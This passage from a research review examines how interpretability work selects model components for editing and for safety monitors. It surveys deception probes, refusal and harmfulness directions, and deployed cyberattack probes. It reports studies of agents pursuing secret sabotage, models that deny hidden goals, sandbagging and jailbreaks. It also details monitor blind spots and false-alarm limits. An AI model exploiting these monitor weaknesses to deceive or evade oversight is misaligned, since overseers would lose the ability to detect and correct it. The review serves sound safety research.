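In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they wanted to remove, but in practice a classifier may rely on an unwanted cue that nobody has labelled. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method for such cases, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on a classifier that identifies professions from short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

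SHIFT first uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each SAE feature would affect the classifier. Here it kept 67 features from Pythia-70M, the small language model that the classifier was built on. The researchers then looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted. They ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, such as one that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

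The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
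| 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and after retraining the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. SHIFT's success depended on human judgement as well as measured effects, because features for gender and features for profession both helped on the biased data, so effects alone would not have separated them. With balanced data, the researchers could separate them by measured effects alone (fourth row), but accuracy on the worst group was lower than with SHIFT.

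The fifth row shows that the type of component matters too. The neurons were much less effective even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them. They gave up on applying SHIFT itself to neurons because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

Marks and colleagues created the gender cue themselves, which probably made it easier to recognise the features to remove. They also tested SHIFT on one simple task with a very small model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extended it to the larger Gemma-2-2B and used a language model to filter the features. Scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made little difference to which autoencoders scored well. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography test with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and ablation again produced most of the improvement.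 However, it chose the features using balanced data, which SHIFT is meant to avoid needing.

How many features are edited may matter as much as which ones. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that individual features in an aircraft classifier could identify parts of an image relevant to the answer. Suppressing one feature where it was most active had almost no effect, and suppressing it everywhere had only a small effect. The classifier's evidence was spread over several features and places, so an edit would need to change many of them together.

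### A procedure for editing

These results support using information to choose candidates and interventions to decide among them:

1. **Shortlist by information.** Record the model on examples with and without the unwanted behaviour, and compare components within each layer. Look for where the relevant information first appears as well as where it is clearest. Gradient estimates can add components that carry little information alone but still affect the output.
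2. **Test by intervention.** Change the candidates on new prompts and compare them with the same number of random components from the same layers. Optimise the edits equally well in both cases. If the random components work just as well, there is no reason to prefer the candidates unless they cause less damage elsewhere.
3. **Remove jointly.** Choose a group by its combined effect, and after removing it, test the remaining components again for backups.
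4. **Check for side effects.** Test unrelated abilities and also closely related ones. After removing a fact about one athlete, for example, check facts about other athletes as well as general language ability.
5. **Check for recovery.** Ask for the removed information in other formats, and retrain the model on half of it to see whether the other half returns. A probe can show whether the information is still present, in which case further training might make it accessible again.

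Reversing the first two steps makes sense when researchers don't know which cue to look for. In SHIFT, for example, researchers measured effects first and then judged what the influential features represented. None of these studies followed the whole procedure. Guo and colleagues came closest in their sports experiment. They used probes to choose layers, edited those layers together, and tested for both side effects and recovery, but they didn't test the candidate layers by intervention before choosing them.

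## Choosing components to monitor unsafe behaviour

A monitor reads a model's activity as the model runs and raises an alarm if the activity suggests unsafe behaviour, such as lying to a user or helping with a cyberattack. It leaves the model unchanged, so the criteria for editing don't automatically apply. In the first small network, for example, editing the ignored copy has no effect, but a monitor could read the coin toss from it without error.

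One view is that a monitor only has to predict unsafe behaviour, so developers should choose the components that predict it best. An experiment on GPT-2 small gives this some support. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied SAE features that respond to particular names. When Munigety changed the prompts, for instance by rewording them, ablating the features had much less effect on the model's answers, but the features still responded to their names, so a monitor that read them would have kept working. However, a name in the prompt is much easier to detect than a lie.

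The opposing view is that a signal the model doesn't use may follow surface cues and disappear when the inputs change. Suppose every lie in a probe's training data is about money. A component that responds to money would predict lying just as well as one that helps produce the lies, so the probe could rely on either. A control task would reveal this only if the researcher had thought to control for topic. When the model later lies about exam results, only the component that helps produce lies still responds. If the model always uses a component to lie, that component has to respond whenever the model lies, whatever the topic.

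This argument has two weak points. Researchers can measure influence only on the inputs they have, but the model may produce the same behaviour through other components on new inputs. An influential component's activity also may not vary with the behaviour. Unit G was essential under zero ablation, but it was always on, so monitoring it would reveal nothing about the behaviour.

A monitor therefore needs informative components on either view. The views differ on whether, among components that predict equally well on familiar inputs, the influential ones predict better when the inputs change. Researchers could test this by training the same kind of probe on influential and uninfluential components and comparing the probes on new kinds of input, at a false-alarm rate low enough for practical use.

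### Causal variables and changed inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues came close to this test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), although they predicted wrong answers instead of unsafe ones. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks for which earlier research had at least partly worked out how the model finds the answer. In one, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the intermediate variables the answer depends on.

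They then trained linear probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. One probe used the causal variables, one used the last token of the prompt (a common default), and one used "background" activity, what remains after removing the causal variables. They tested the probes on familiar inputs and on inputs with changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos or a different currency sign. The table gives the AUROC on familiar inputs, then the average AUROC over two kinds of change.

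| Task | Causal variables | Last token | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a price | 0.96, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.58 |
| Choosing the right name | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.53 | 0.74, 0.65 |
| Recalling facts | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.82 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.71 |
| Following an instruction | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Average | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.88, 0.71 | 0.73, 0.68 |

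The rows for prices and facts are the best evidence for the causal view, because the first two probes did equally well on familiar inputs but the probe on causal variables did better after the inputs changed. In the last two tasks, these two probes scored the same, probably because the causal variables are located at the last token. The background probe is a less useful comparison because it was already worse before the inputs changed, though it still beat the probe on causal variables for three of the ten changes.

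The most robust method was an intervention rather than a probe. It copies a causal variable's value from the new input into runs that the model got right, and checks whether the output changes as it should. This gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes, but needs several extra runs of the model for each input.

Huang and colleagues also found activity in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right. They suggest that the model computes these early variables correctly even when it later makes a mistake. A component that influences the output is therefore not necessarily a useful one to monitor.

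### Splitting a truth probe into features

A working probe may get some of its signal from activity that the model uses and some from activity that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". A truth probe on layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

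One ranking of a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features was based on how closely each feature's writing direction aligned with the probe's direction. Another used gradients to estimate how sensitive the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" was to each feature's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features in each list were missing from the other.

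Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features that were high in both rankings. This changed 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random features.

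The comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers selected them partly for their effect on the output. If that were the whole explanation, features chosen for output sensitivity alone should do at least as well. The researchers tested such a set too, using 16 features in each group:

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
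| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Sensitivity alone did no better than alignment alone. One likely reason is that both rankings ignore how active a feature is. Ablating a feature that is almost always near zero changes little, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

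The first row qualifies the claim in the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*. The researchers chose these features by finding a small set that could reproduce the probe's reading, which depends on both alignment and activation, without using any information about the model's output. Yet ablating these features changed more answers than ablating any other set, and almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). The probe therefore did help identify influential features when the researchers also considered how active the features were. The paper's negative result applies only to choosing features by alignment alone.

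The experiment also doesn't show that the shared features control honesty. Removing them in a test on 800 statements changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. The features seem to carry evidence for answering "True".

These results come from one probe on one layer of one model. Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a second probe, which detects cheating in computer code, but the autoencoder captured only 26% of that probe's signal, so ablating the autoencoder's features barely affected the probe. They also didn't test whether monitors trained on the shared features or on the probe-only features work better on new kinds of input. Their work therefore shows that the two ways of choosing features give different results, but not which would give the better monitor.

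### Probes for confidence

Probes that estimate how likely a model is to answer a question correctly seem to depend on mostly the same components as the model's answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last layer of eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They then intervened on the models and measured the effect on both the answer and the probe's confidence.

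One experiment used causal tracing, but removed the subject from each question instead of adding noise to it. The prediction was that restoring the activations at one place in the network would recover the same fraction of the probe's lost confidence as of the right answer's lost probability. For most questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation between places. Another experiment zero-ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at a time. Layers that mattered more for accuracy also tended to matter more for confidence. This relation was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but weaker than in the first experiment, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33.

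Some overlap is unavoidable because the probe reads the last layer, where the model has nearly finished its answer, and zeroing an early layer can damage everything that follows. In one of the exceptions, when the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the probe more confident but the right answer less likely.

Confidence probes that depend on the same components as the model's answer are a difficult case for the view that causal use makes a signal trustworthy. Teplica and colleagues note that these probes are among the best methods on familiar kinds of question but generalise poorly to new ones.

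### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers also have to decide which variable to monitor. Monitoring only the direction that drives refusals could miss harmful requests that the model answers, even though most requests that a model refuses are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activity at the last token of the user's request mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, even if the model goes on to answer it. At the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, activity mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

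Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally says "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction did not change it.

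The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" is a typical refusal word. Steering towards refusal also produced "No" when the request was harmful, even though the correct answer was then "Certainly". The refusal direction may therefore make "No" more likely regardless of whether the model classes the request as harmful.

Later work confirms the separation more clearly than the causal effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's judgements, but in a Llama model the effect disappeared when the researchers compared it with steering of the same size along a random direction.

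The signal closest to a behaviour is not always the best one to monitor, because a request can get past a model's refusals while the model's harmfulness signal stays high. Zhao and colleagues report that this happens with some jailbreaks, and also after fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests. Their monitor, Latent Guard, reads the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the prompts in one category of jailbreak, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify text. A monitor that read the refusal direction could correctly predict that the model was about to comply, but it would not detect whether the request was harmful.

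However, a monitor that reads the model's own signal of harm can miss harmful requests that the model answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested three internal monitors, including a version of Latent Guard, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless requests. The monitors caught 66–71% of the harmful requests that the model refused but only 21–24% of those it answered. If a model answers a request because its harm signal is too low, a monitor that reads the same signal will miss the request for the same reason.

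A signal that the model causally uses is more valuable when the monitor has to detect something about the model's own conduct, such as a lie that the model represents as false. When the model can misjudge the thing being monitored, a signal that fails on different inputs than the model does would be more useful, even if the model made no use of it. Such signals may be hard to find, since Karne also reports that combining existing monitors helped little.

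### Deception probes on new kinds of input

Research on deception probes shows that the choice of components can matter a lot when inputs change. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model had to report on its trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

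The network's activity contained enough information for better results. Yoo and Skapars divided the activity into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them, and searched the first 100 for those that helped on the new data. With only 8–15 of them, a probe trained on the role-playing data reached about 0.93 on trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. Keeping the directions that the original probe weighted most brought no such improvement, so the most informative directions on the role-playing data were not the ones that stayed informative on the new data.

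The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, which a developer would not have for a kind of deception nobody has seen yet. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. They didn't ablate any of the directions, so we don't know whether the ones that generalise are also the ones the model uses. Testing this would bear on the disagreement about monitors.

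A single probe may also not be enough. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that deception probes respond to spurious cues and raise false alarms on honest replies. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 from choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results. The paper recommends using different probes for different threats.

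More varied training data seems to reduce this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. They tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" An agent pursuing the secret task would be lying if it answered "No". They then compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

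The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a low false-positive rate. When 1% of innocent steps were flagged, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25–28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The thresholds were set on the test data, so the false-positive rate could be higher in practice.

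The probes also worked on lies that nobody could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial could be true for one model and false for another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. One model had learned to promote a fictional company only to business customers. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, perhaps because the hidden goal was not active.

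These probes read six layers spaced evenly through the model, which were not selected for causal influence. Their performance on one of the collections kept improving with more training data, which supports the view that prediction is enough if the data are varied. But the probes may still rely on signals that the model uses. On the hidden goals, measuring how strongly the model's output favoured "Yes" or "No" worked about as well as one of the paper's more complex types of probe (median AUROC 0.913 against 0.908), so the relevant information was also reaching the output.

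Another experiment shows that a monitor can work without any causal link to the behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed transcripts of tasks carried out by Gemini to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activity detected false statements in the transcripts with an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM's activity could not have caused anything that Gemini did. This can work only when the transcript contains signs of deception. It would not help distinguish a lie from an identically worded honest denial.

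### False alarms and deployed probes

A probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms to be useful.

The rarity of deception makes this worse. Suppose that one turn in 1,000 is deceptive and that these rates apply to single turns:

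| Share of honest turns flagged | Lies caught in 100,000 turns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 of 100 | About 2,000 |
| 1% | 19 of 100 | About 1,000 |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but misses so many lies that false alarms per lie caught rise from about 35 to 53. False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a monitor flags 1% of innocent steps, an honest agent that takes 100 steps will trigger one false alarm on average. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be an obstacle to deploying their probes.

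*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are a particular concern for these probes because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because of which token positions the probes used. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 1 for harm and the rest score 0, a probe that averages over all positions gives the prompt a score of 0.002, while a probe that takes the highest score gives it 1. The researchers got better results on long prompts with probes that take the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. Probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly.

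They also combined probes with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model, which reads the prompt itself. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and used the language model for less than 10% of prompts. It did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Kramár and colleagues chose among their designs by measuring errors, not by intervening on the model. This makes sense when developers have labelled examples of the inputs they expect, but it gives less assurance about behaviour for which they have no examples. A design that tests well may also become less accurate later, since Jayabahu cites reports that training pressure can make internal signals less reliable. In those cases, developers could also check a probe by intervening on the components it reads. So far, the evidence that this identifies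 better monitors comes from predicting wrong answers, not from detecting deception or sabotage.
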